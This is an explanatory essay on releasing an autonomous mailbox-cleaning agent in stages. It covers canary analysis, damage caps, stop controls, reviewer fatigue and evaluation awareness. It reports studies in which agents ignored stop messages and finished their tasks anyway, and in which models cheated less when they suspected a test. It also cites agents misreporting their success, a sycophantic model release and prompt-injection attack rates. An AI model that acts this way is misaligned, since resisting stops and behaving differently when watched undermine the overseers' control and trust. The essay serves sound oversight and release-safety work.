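Requiring approval slows the agent down and makes its job easier. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each deletion approves six a minute. The agent would delete about 150 a minute on its own, so the mail server receives 4% of the deletions it would otherwise get. Each approval also reminds the agent of the approval rule, which could hide that the rule was lost when its context was compacted. The harness should therefore log every deletion it blocks. An agent that keeps trying to delete without approval isn't ready to work alone, even if every attempt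 was blocked.

*MetaRoute-Bench* recommends starting live work with low-risk tasks under hard limits on cost and time. Old newsletters would be suitable if the agent gets thousands of them rather than forty.

### How a canary works

A canary is a small share of real traffic that gets the new version first. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. This limits the damage but makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so engineers have to measure the canary separately and compare it with a control group on the old version.

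The two groups should differ only in their version. Slides from QCon New York (2015) show Netflix dividing 100 servers into 88 that ran the old version as usual, six that ran the new one, and six that ran the old one as the control. Netflix and Google later released Kayenta, an open-source tool for judging canaries. According to *Google Taps Netflix for Open Source Canary Analysis*, Kayenta's control is a newly started copy of the old version. Presumably this is because a server that has been running for weeks can differ from a fresh one in ways unrelated to the release.

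The mailbox company has no older agent to serve as a control, so it can use employees whose agent still needs approval. *MetaRoute-Bench* suggests a stepped-wedge comparison, in which groups get the new system one after another and those still waiting are the control. Google considers before-and-after comparisons riskier, because people may use a service differently at the weekend than on a Monday.

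The company should choose its metrics and limits before the canary starts. Google recommends at most about a dozen metrics, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice. A noisy metric causes false alarms, and operators may then ignore the canary. For the mailbox agent, good metrics would be the number of messages that owners restore from the trash, wrong decisions on planted emails, skipped messages and blocked actions.

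Kayenta compares the canary and the control on each metric with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* defines the score as the percentage of metrics that show no significant difference. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with thresholds of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result. A pass promotes the release, a marginal score sends the decision to a person, and a failure triggers a rollback.

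Relying on a score like this can be dangerous when releasing an agent. If one of 20 metrics counts wrongly deleted contracts and only that one gets worse, the score is 95 and the release passes. Spinnaker advises putting critical metrics in their own group. In Google's internal system, a single failed check fails the whole release (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*). That is the better rule for serious harm. But Google's system also learns which differences are normal, so a dangerous release may eventually pass if engineers keep retrying it.

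Google's system needs at least five minutes of data, but processing a mailbox takes much longer than handling a web request. Google advises that a canary for slow work last at least as long as one unit of work, which is seven hours for the company's largest mailbox. Some faults take even longer to appear. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors releases in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system looks for immediate faults within an hour of each deployment and for slow ones over 30 days. Engineers found one fault more than 32 hours after a deployment. In eight months, the system caught 155 critical failures early in releases to the machines that host customers' software, and no bad release to those machines caused a major outage.

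Gandalf also combines signals from many groups of machines, because a fault can be minor in each group but serious overall. If the mailbox agent loses one invoice in each of 40 mailboxes, each employee may think the loss too minor to report, but together the 40 invoices could show that the agent misreads a particular supplier's mail. Months may pass before an employee looks for a deleted contract, so the company shouldn't rely on complaints to detect faults.

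When a canary release of ordinary software fails, the company restores the old version. Restoring an agent's old version leaves its mistakes in the mailbox, so the company also has to undo them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand what will stop the canary and who has the authority to stop it, and recording any actions taken to repair the damage. As in a trial, any change to the agent means restarting the canary.

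Canaries catch only some faults, even in conventional software. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

### What a one per cent canary misses

A canary that gets 1% of the traffic puts only 1% of the full load on a shared limit. Suppose a service would reach its limit at 60% of full use, and the company releases the agent to 1%, 5%, 25%, 50% and then 100% of users. The first four stages stay below the limit, so the failure appears only when everyone has the agent.

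If the canary and the control share a limit, both slow down when they reach it, and comparing them shows no difference. Davidovič and Beyer say that Google's system checks whether the canary is worse than the control, not whether the service is healthy. Google therefore also recommends absolute thresholds, such as a maximum error rate.

Conflicts between agents are even harder to find this way. A 1% canary of a 10,000-agent fleet has 100 agents, which form 4,950 pairs. The full fleet has about 50 million pairs, so the canary includes only about one in 10,000 of the pairs that could conflict over a shared record.

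A random canary will probably also miss the heaviest users. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 users have enormous mailboxes. Each has a 99% chance of being outside a random 1% sample, so the chance that all ten are outside it is about

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Larger samples still miss them surprisingly often.

| Share of users in the canary | Chance of including no heavy user |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
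| 25% | 6% |

A sample must cover about 26% of users to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a very large mailbox. By then, 2,600 people are using an agent that may never have worked on a mailbox that size.

### Choosing heavy users and concentrating the load

The simplest remedy is to choose canary users by mailbox size, taking some from each of several groups, such as small, typical and very large. Heavy users have the most to lose, so the agent should first pass tests on copies of their mailboxes, and the company should be able to reverse the agent's deletions. Microsoft takes a similar approach with Azure, releasing to lightly used regions before busier ones.

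If the company knows a shared limit, it can also measure how much of the limit each stage uses and project the use at full release. In the earlier example, the 25% stage would use about 42% of the limit, so full release would need about 167%, which is well over the limit. But this projection fails for limits that nobody has listed and for problems that grow faster than the number of users, such as conflicts between pairs of agents.

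Another remedy is to concentrate the load. *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes how Facebook sent more and more live traffic to one group of servers or one data centre to find out how much it could handle. The system raised the load in steps of around 15%, then by as little as 1% as measurements such as response time approached their limits, and stopped when any of them reached its limit. In one test, a group of servers reached only 75% of its capacity, although the target was 93%. Early tests stopped at about 70% of theoretical capacity, but later ones regularly exceeded 90% because engineers had fixed bottlenecks that they could see only under load.

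A company with 10,000 users could put its 100 canary users on a separate unit with 1% of the planned servers and quotas. Those users would load the unit as heavily as 10,000 users would load the full system. But the method is riskier with agents than it was for Facebook, because Facebook could move traffic to other servers within minutes, while moving an agent to another server doesn't restore the mail it has deleted.

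The mailbox company has an easier task because it plans to run only three agents at a time. If the canary consists of the largest mailbox and two typical ones, and all three agents start together, it already tests the provider's limit under the load of full use. Later stages add mailboxes but no more parallel work.

### Two releases that went wrong

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the update was live for 78 minutes. The Stack puts the number of affected systems at over 8.5 million, an average of about 109,000 a minute. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were not back online until 29 July.

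CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update's patterns for detecting attacks had 21 fields, but the program that checked them received only 20 values. In tests and earlier updates, the 21st field had contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never had to look for the missing value. The July update was the first to require that value, and the program crashed when it read past the end of its data.

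CrowdStrike's evidence for the release looked good but didn't cover patterns that used the 21st field. This type of pattern had passed a stress test in March, and four earlier sets had worked without trouble, but none of them had used that field. The stress test had raised the load without varying the inputs enough.

A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because computers crashed soon after receiving the update, whatever their size or load. CrowdStrike released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it sent pattern updates to everyone at once. It has since started releasing pattern updates in stages too, with a waiting period at each stage. Changes to an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and harness settings should go through the same stages as a new model.

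OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, with a small number of users and still released a faulty version. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results and completed the release on 25 April 2025.

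A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it measured signals such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, and a flattering model can do well on both. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the training and the test partly rewarded the same thing. OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. The mailbox company would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by employee satisfaction, because employees may be happy with an empty inbox until they need a message that is no longer there.

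By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and that it will give some releases first to volunteers who can provide direct feedback.

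### A browser agent released in stages

Anthropic released its browser agent more gradually. The agent, Claude for Chrome, can click, type and fill in forms using the accounts its user is logged in to. The pilot began on 26 August 2025 (PPC Land, *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users*) with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. Anthropic extended access to everyone on that plan in November 2025, and later to its other paid plans. In 2026, it moved the agent from testing to general availability on all paid plans.

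The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to make the agent act against its user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company has improved its defences by training its models on a growing library of attacks, including some found by monitoring real use. By 2026, none of the attacks in the test developed for the pilot succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, even without extra safeguards.

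Anthropic therefore retired that test and used stronger attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 17.6% for the older Opus 4.5. With the safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity situations. If Anthropic had kept the pilot's test, it would have recorded a perfect score and been unable to measure the remaining weakness. The testers planted these attacks, so the results don't show how often real users will encounter one. An agent with millions of users is also a more attractive target than a pilot with 1,000.

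General availability probably brought in more users, and it reduced supervision at the same time. A classifier now checks by default whether each action is safe and matches the user's request, so the agent no longer needs a person's approval for every action. If successful attacks become more common, it will be harder to tell whether attackers are putting in more effort or the classifier is a weaker safeguard than a person's approval. The mailbox company can avoid this problem by changing the number of mailboxes and the level of supervision in separate stages.

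### Capping the damage

Stages limit how many people a failure can affect. A damage cap limits how much an agent can do before someone stops it. If the agent takes *r* actions a minute, stopping it takes *t* minutes, and each wrong action costs *c*, the maximum loss is

*r* × *t* × *c*

The time *t* starts with the first wrong action, not with the decision to stop. Suppose three agents each delete 150 messages a minute, all wrongly. An employee notices after 20 minutes, takes five more to reach someone who can stop the agents, and the stop takes another minute to work. In those 26 minutes, the agents delete 11,700 messages. If finding and restoring each one costs 50 cents of staff time, the loss is $5,850. Different caps would reduce this loss as follows.

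| Cap | Maximum messages deleted | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,700 | $5,850 |
| An automatic alert that shortens the time to stop to 5 minutes | 2,250 | $1,125 |
| 10 deletions a minute for each agent | 780 | $390 |
| 500 deletions in total, then a person checks | 500 | $250 |

Only the cap on total deletions works no matter how long people take to notice a problem. But it takes effort, because 10,000 deletions in a typical mailbox would need 20 checks. The rate limit would stretch the same work to nearly 17 hours. The company could start with a low total cap and raise it at each stage.

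The calculation should use the fastest rate the tools allow, not the agent's usual rate. If a batch command deletes 100 messages at a time, Gmail's quota allows 12,000 deletions a minute, enough to empty a typical mailbox in under two minutes. The harness should therefore count messages instead of commands, or withhold the batch command, and in either case it has to keep a running total. Partnership on AI similarly recommends controls before each action, during execution and across steps.

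Delayed deletion reduces *c*. The harness can move messages to a holding folder, and a separate program can delete them permanently after 90 days, or longer if employees need some records only once a year. An employee who notices a missing message during that time can restore it with almost no effort. Outgoing mail can also be delayed by ten minutes. Payments are often impossible to reverse, so they need especially tight caps.

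### A stop that works without the agent's cooperation

Yue's stop messages failed because they reached the agent as ordinary conversation. Even an agent that notices a request to stop may carry on. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and told them to halt partway through. When the stop message was in a command's output, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agents didn't mention it or stop in any of the 20 runs. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, the agents acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the task.

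A later experiment with six models compared asking agents to stop with forcing them to stop. When the agents could choose, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those 28 runs were with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the harness ended the run as soon as it detected the halt message, all 120 runs stopped. Enforcement would also work with newer models because it depends on the harness, but the rate at which agents choose to stop might be different. The harness can stop only what runs through it.

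Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that revoking an agent's login or cutting its connection works no matter what the model writes. Perez also warns that a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere. In the mailbox company's system, the program that resends failed requests could keep sending deletions after the agent has stopped. Stopping the agent also doesn't restore anything already deleted.

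The company needs a stop control that an employee can reach from a phone and that must bypass the queue for the agent's work. In the queue described earlier, which can handle 60 tasks an hour and receives 59, a stop command would take an hour on average to get through. The control should make the harness refuse all further tool calls, cancel waiting requests, and revoke the agents' access to the mail server.

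The company should rehearse the stop while three agents are working at full speed on copies of real mailboxes, and again during the burst test, when queues are longest. Someone who didn't build the system should stop the agents, without knowing when the alarm will come. The company should record how long that person takes to find the control, when the mail server logs the last deletion, and whether anything restarts by itself. The server may still accept the old login for several minutes after the company revokes it.

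Teams should also rehearse rollback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows full deployment only after a team has tested its rollback and monitoring, and after its outage, CrowdStrike promised to add rollback tests. The mailbox company can have the agents trash 10,000 messages in a copy of a mailbox. It can then restore them from the record of the agents' actions and check that nothing is missing and that messages the owner had deleted stay deleted. The company should also use the slowest stop time from its drills in the damage calculation. If that time is 40 minutes instead of 26, the three agents could delete 18,000 messages before they stop, and the company needs a tighter cap.

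## When reviewers tire or the agent recognises a test

Caps and stop controls limit the damage once somebody notices a mistake. In a small trial, somebody usually notices because one person can read everything the agent does. In full use, the same person has far more actions to review. The agent may also act differently once its surroundings no longer look like a test. Either change can make a trial misleading, even if its tasks are full-sized.

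### From approving to monitoring

People supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions in Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. More experienced users did so in around 9%.

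The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. A manager who watched only the median would have missed this change in the long runs, which are the hardest to supervise.

Auto-approval may have risen because months of good results made users complacent. Anthropic thinks the rise is mostly a sensible change of method, in which users gain experience and move from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, but not strongly. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The study shows that experienced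 users watch the agent at least some of the time, but it didn't measure how many harmful actions they let through.

Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, but an employee whose agent has deleted the wrong contract has no similar test. Monitoring may therefore work less well for mailboxes than for code.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers can tire when they must approve every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and over time stopped paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. By August 2026 the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

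A reviewer with a high approval rate may still be paying attention. If 97% of the proposed actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. To tell an attentive reviewer from an inattentive one, somebody has to plant a dangerous action and see whether the reviewer approves it.

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by giving 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers caught it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

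An automated classifier caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16, so adding a tired human to the classifier helped even less than the testers' low detection rate suggests.

The testers were probably less careful than an owner would be because they had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. The drop within a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

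### What the classifier does

The classifier is part of auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced in March as a safer alternative to switching off all permission prompts. Auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. It sends everything else to the classifier, a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

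A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, then a slower second stage reasons about what the first one blocked and releases most of it. Anthropic gave these error rates at launch.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
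| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history. Similarly, an agent told to tidy up a mailbox may not have consent to delete messages permanently.

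Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, agrees that a classifier is useful but wants fixed limits too, such as withholding some tools from the agent. It argues that approving each action can't be the main safeguard at scale. In the approval stage of the mailbox company's release, the people approving actions may therefore have contributed little to clean results.

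### Fifty actions a day and five thousand

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check an action properly. In a trial with 50 actions a day, checking them all takes 25 minutes. With 5,000 actions a day, it takes almost 42 hours, which is more than five people can do working full time. If the company keeps one reviewer for the same 25 minutes a day, each action gets 0.3 seconds.

The trial's reviewer also judges at most 50 actions a day, stopping just before the point at which Anthropic's testers performed worst. The detection rate in the trial is therefore a best case.

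The company can choose which actions the reviewer sees. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from a model's reading of single actions, nearly half of them in software engineering, so another company's share could be quite different. At that rate, 40 of the 5,000 actions would be irreversible, and the reviewer could check only those before they happen. If ten of the 5,000 were dangerous and a classifier with the launch error rates examined them all, it would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 20 harmless ones.

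| What the reviewer checks | Actions a day | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,000 | 42 hours |
| Irreversible actions, before they happen | 40 | 20 minutes |
| Actions the classifier blocked | 28 | 14 minutes |
| A random sample of the rest | 100 | 50 minutes |

The last three rows take 84 minutes in total, preferably split across several sittings or between people. For the mailbox agent, the number of irreversible actions depends on the harness. If deleted mail goes to a holding folder first, the reviewer can concentrate on outgoing mail and on the program that empties the folder.

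Unlike the other checks, the random sample is mainly useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, including in ways that neither the classifier nor the list of irreversible actions covers. It hardly protects anyone, because the classifier misses about two of the day's ten dangerous actions and the sample has at most a 4% chance of including either of them.

That estimate also depends on the share of failures the reviewer detects. If the reviewer detects 13.6% of them, as the testers did, 300 actions with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, not 1%.

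### Planting errors for the reviewer

The company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors, as it already does for the agent. For example, it might plant a proposal to delete a signed contract along with 30 newsletters. The harness must ensure that approving this proposal deletes nothing.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to between 71% and 87%. The errors should appear throughout the session, including its last hour, and be about as hard to spot as real ones. They should also be rare, because a reviewer who sees one on every page will be more alert than one who has seen nothing wrong for a week.

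If reviewers catch fewer failures after 50 items, the company can end each session at 50. It can also ask them to approve plans instead of single actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. This is probably partly because plans are more a matter of taste than most commands are. Still, a person can judge "delete newsletters from these 40 senders that are over two years old" more easily than 10,000 separate deletions. The harness then has to block any action outside the approved plan, because the agent may not follow it.

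### How often models recognise a test

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer says a new model is safer than the last one, the developer means that the new model scored better on tests that somebody built. Such scores may be misleading if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without saying so. Anthropic therefore uses interpretability tools to look for signs of suspicion in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on testing published with Claude Mythos Preview, and reports suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests in April 2026.

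In November, Anthropic reported a stricter measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher meant the suspicion was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% and the 43% measure different things, so they don't show a rise between April and November. However, the four November figures suggest that newer models recognise tests more often.

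These rates come from safety tests, some of which stage extreme situations. A mailbox trial might look more ordinary, but a detail such as 150 messages all arriving on the same day could reveal that it is a test. Models can recognise ordinary benchmarks too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

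### What recognition does to behaviour

A model that recognises a test might not change its behaviour. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

Some experiments show models behaving better when they suspect a test. When Anthropic suppressed one internal signal of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion. Suppressing other such signals, or random ones, had much smaller effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research, also reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. According to a passage quoted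 by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it had so little confidence in them. The model's outputs had often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests.

Peralice, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, gave Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Adding one line telling the models that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, the newest model, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single scenario, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

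The best opposing evidence comes from OpenAI. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

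The two experiments may be consistent. The line that changed Fable 5.2 described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which is close to naming the objective, so models may be responding to what they infer the tester wants. A mailbox agent that takes the trial for a test of thoroughness might delete too much, and one that takes it for a test of obedience might be unusually careful. The company could then reject a good agent in the first case or promote a bad one in the second.

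The company can work out roughly how much is at risk. Suppose the agent never fails in runs it recognises as tests, and recognises a share *r* of them. Of *n* clean runs, only (1 − *r*)*n* then say anything about real use, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there becomes

3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*)

With 300 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is 1% if the agent recognises none of them as tests, 1.8% if it recognises 43%, and about 10% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises every run, more runs of the same kind won't help. The calculation is pessimistic, since recognition rarely removes every failure, but it shows that recognition does limited harm at moderate rates and ruins the trial only when it is very high.

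### The economics of starting small

Low stakes can also distinguish a trial from full use, a problem economists studied long before AI agents existed. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considered a person who repeatedly relies on an informant without knowing whether the informant is a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, but an enemy also has a reason to do so at first, because accurate information builds the trust that makes a later lie effective. The enemy lies once the stakes are high enough to justify losing that trust.

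A clean record is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that a disloyal partner would have betrayed by then. Suppose someone is initially 90% sure that a partner is loyal. If every disloyal partner waits for full stakes, loyal and disloyal partners have identical records until then, so the confidence stays at 90% however long the clean record gets. If half of the remaining disloyal partners betray at each stage, three clean stages raise it to 98.6%.

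Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Renegotiation*, let both partners be unsure of each other and let the stakes grow over time. Starting small makes cooperation possible between partners who would never risk full stakes at once, because an early betrayal costs little and exposes the disloyal. How fast the stakes grow matters as well. In a simplified version, let *a* be the stakes now, *a*′ the stakes at the next stage, and *δ* the value today of one unit at the next stage. If a disloyal partner gains only by betrayal, in proportion to the stakes, waiting pays when

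*δa*′ > *a*

With *δ* = 0.9, a disloyal partner waits if the stakes grow by more than about 11% per stage, and otherwise betrays at once, while little is at risk. Slow growth therefore exposes disloyal partners early. Going from a test account of 150 messages to a mailbox of 20,000 is a 133-fold jump, which rewards them for waiting.

The point about evidence applies to agents whatever their motives. A clean record at low stakes counts as evidence only if a faulty agent would sometimes have failed there. An agent that is careful in anything that looks like a test has a threshold failure in which the stakes are the scale variable.

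The point about speed applies less well. In the models, the partner remembers earlier stages, expects later ones and gains from betrayal. A mailbox agent usually starts each session without memories of the last, doesn't know the company's release plan, and gains nothing from deleting a contract. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found no strategic deception over long tasks, although deception is what monitoring is most likely to miss. Raising the stakes by 11% at a time would therefore be a very slow way to guard against behaviour nobody has yet observed in ordinary use.

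The threat of ending the relationship also deters a human partner from betrayal, but it is not clear that this threat means anything to an agent. In the simplified model, a betrayal is obvious, whereas a wrongly deleted email can go unnoticed for months. But unlike an employer with a new employee, the company can copy the agent and the mailbox and present the agent with the full stakes as often as it likes, without losing anything.

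### Making the trial resemble real use

Copies of real mailboxes are the first remedy for both test recognition and the problem of scale. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. A copied mailbox has years of correspondence, with replies that match the messages they answer. The realistic mail server and planted emails from the earlier tests help for the same reason.

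The company can check whether recognition matters by running the same tasks with and without a line saying that the account is a test. Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave the same either way. With 50 runs of each kind, an effect as large as Fable 5.2's would produce about 17 failures without the line and three or four with it. This method can't reveal an effect on failures that are already rare, and it doesn't help if the agent recognises the test without the line.

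Evidence from real use avoids more of the problem. OpenAI now simulates the deployment of new models before releasing them, as it explains in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has the new model continue from the same context. The mailbox company could do the same with saved sessions from its approval stage, letting the new agent propose the next action without carrying it out. The sessions should be recent. OpenAI warns that old public conversations may not reveal the failures that occur in current use, or may not reveal them at the same rate.

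Limited real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that staff encountered while trying out a model built for long tasks, and that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. Logs can provide such evidence at a larger scale. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

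Once the canary is running, the company can compare it with the trial on the same measure, such as attempted deletions without approval per 1,000 decisions. OpenAI has begun to track this kind of gap. If the agent makes two such attempts per 1,000 decisions in copied mailboxes and nine in live ones, the copies were too easy or too obviously copies, and the company should distrust its other results from them. The company can't make this comparison before the canary runs. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even indirect measures of a test's realism have to be checked against data from real use. Until the company has that data, it should keep the caps and permissions in the harness, which apply whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested.

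## Deciding to extend autonomy, and when to start again

Caps and permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but somebody still has to decide whether it should have more autonomy. Companies, researchers and governments have published rules for this decision. Most of these rules are based on the number of good results and give little weight to the scale or workload at which the agent achieved them.

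### Promotion on a track record

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) gives exact criteria for promoting agents that help release software. The agent starts by making recommendations and can then earn three promotions. The last column of the table gives the worst true rates compatible with barely passing, at 95% confidence.

| Promotion to | Requirement | Worst true rates |
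|---|---|---|
| Acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 72% accuracy |
| Acting alone within narrow limits | 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions | 80% agreement |
| Acting alone, with a kill switch and audits | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments | 90% success, 3% violations |

The 3% follows from the rule of three. An agent that handles 5,000 requests a day could pass all three stages and still break policy 150 times a day.

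None of the three promotions requires the agent to handle larger tasks or a heavier load first. In one example, an agent at the middle level may reverse a release by itself only while the release gets at most 20% of traffic. The last promotion removes such limits, so the agent could start reversing releases that get all traffic when it has only been tested on releases that get a fifth or less.

Baqar and colleagues describe harder tests that inject failures at rates of up to 15% and replay at least 100 past incidents, but they use these to evaluate their method, not as conditions for promotion. Their case study also shows how loosely people can apply such conditions. Operators overrode the agent in 12.6% of decisions according to the results table and 14.3% according to the text. Both figures put agreement below the 90% required for the agent to act alone, yet it was acting alone by the fifth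 week. The rates cover the whole study, so agreement may have been higher when the agent was promoted. The paper also describes the results as anonymised or simulated.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells a platform for running agents, describes a more automatic scheme in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. Every agent starts with read-only tools, however well it did in tests. Software then scores its last 50 actions from 0 to 100 for accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. To get full access, an agent must sustain a score of at least 96. Safety also has its own minimum, so an efficient but unsafe agent can't pass on its average score. An agent that falls below that minimum loses autonomy immediately.

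Immediate demotion is a good rule, but 50 actions are too few. If all 50 are clean, the failure rate could still be 6%. The window also covers less time as the agent gets busier, from a full day at 50 requests a day to about 14 minutes at 5,000, so a good score may not include any work from a busy hour. Baqar and colleagues avoid this problem by running each phase for at least two weeks.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) focuses on whether an organisation can control its agent. It defines five readiness levels, from an agent confined to a test environment to one that carries out approved workflows under enforced policies and continuous monitoring. Evaluators score 12 areas, such as tool safety and behaviour after a failure. In the highest-risk areas, software must enforce the rules while the agent runs.

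One of Sure's scenarios is a request for a $75,000 payment under a policy that requires approval above $50,000. The system must hold the payment, then release it when the evaluator repeats the request with approval. This tests the approval control directly, whereas a hundred correct $20 payments would not test it at all. Sure also recommends injecting faults such as outdated documents and missing approvals. It asks whether the agent can be scaled safely, but gives no run counts or load tests that would answer the question.

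### Official guidance

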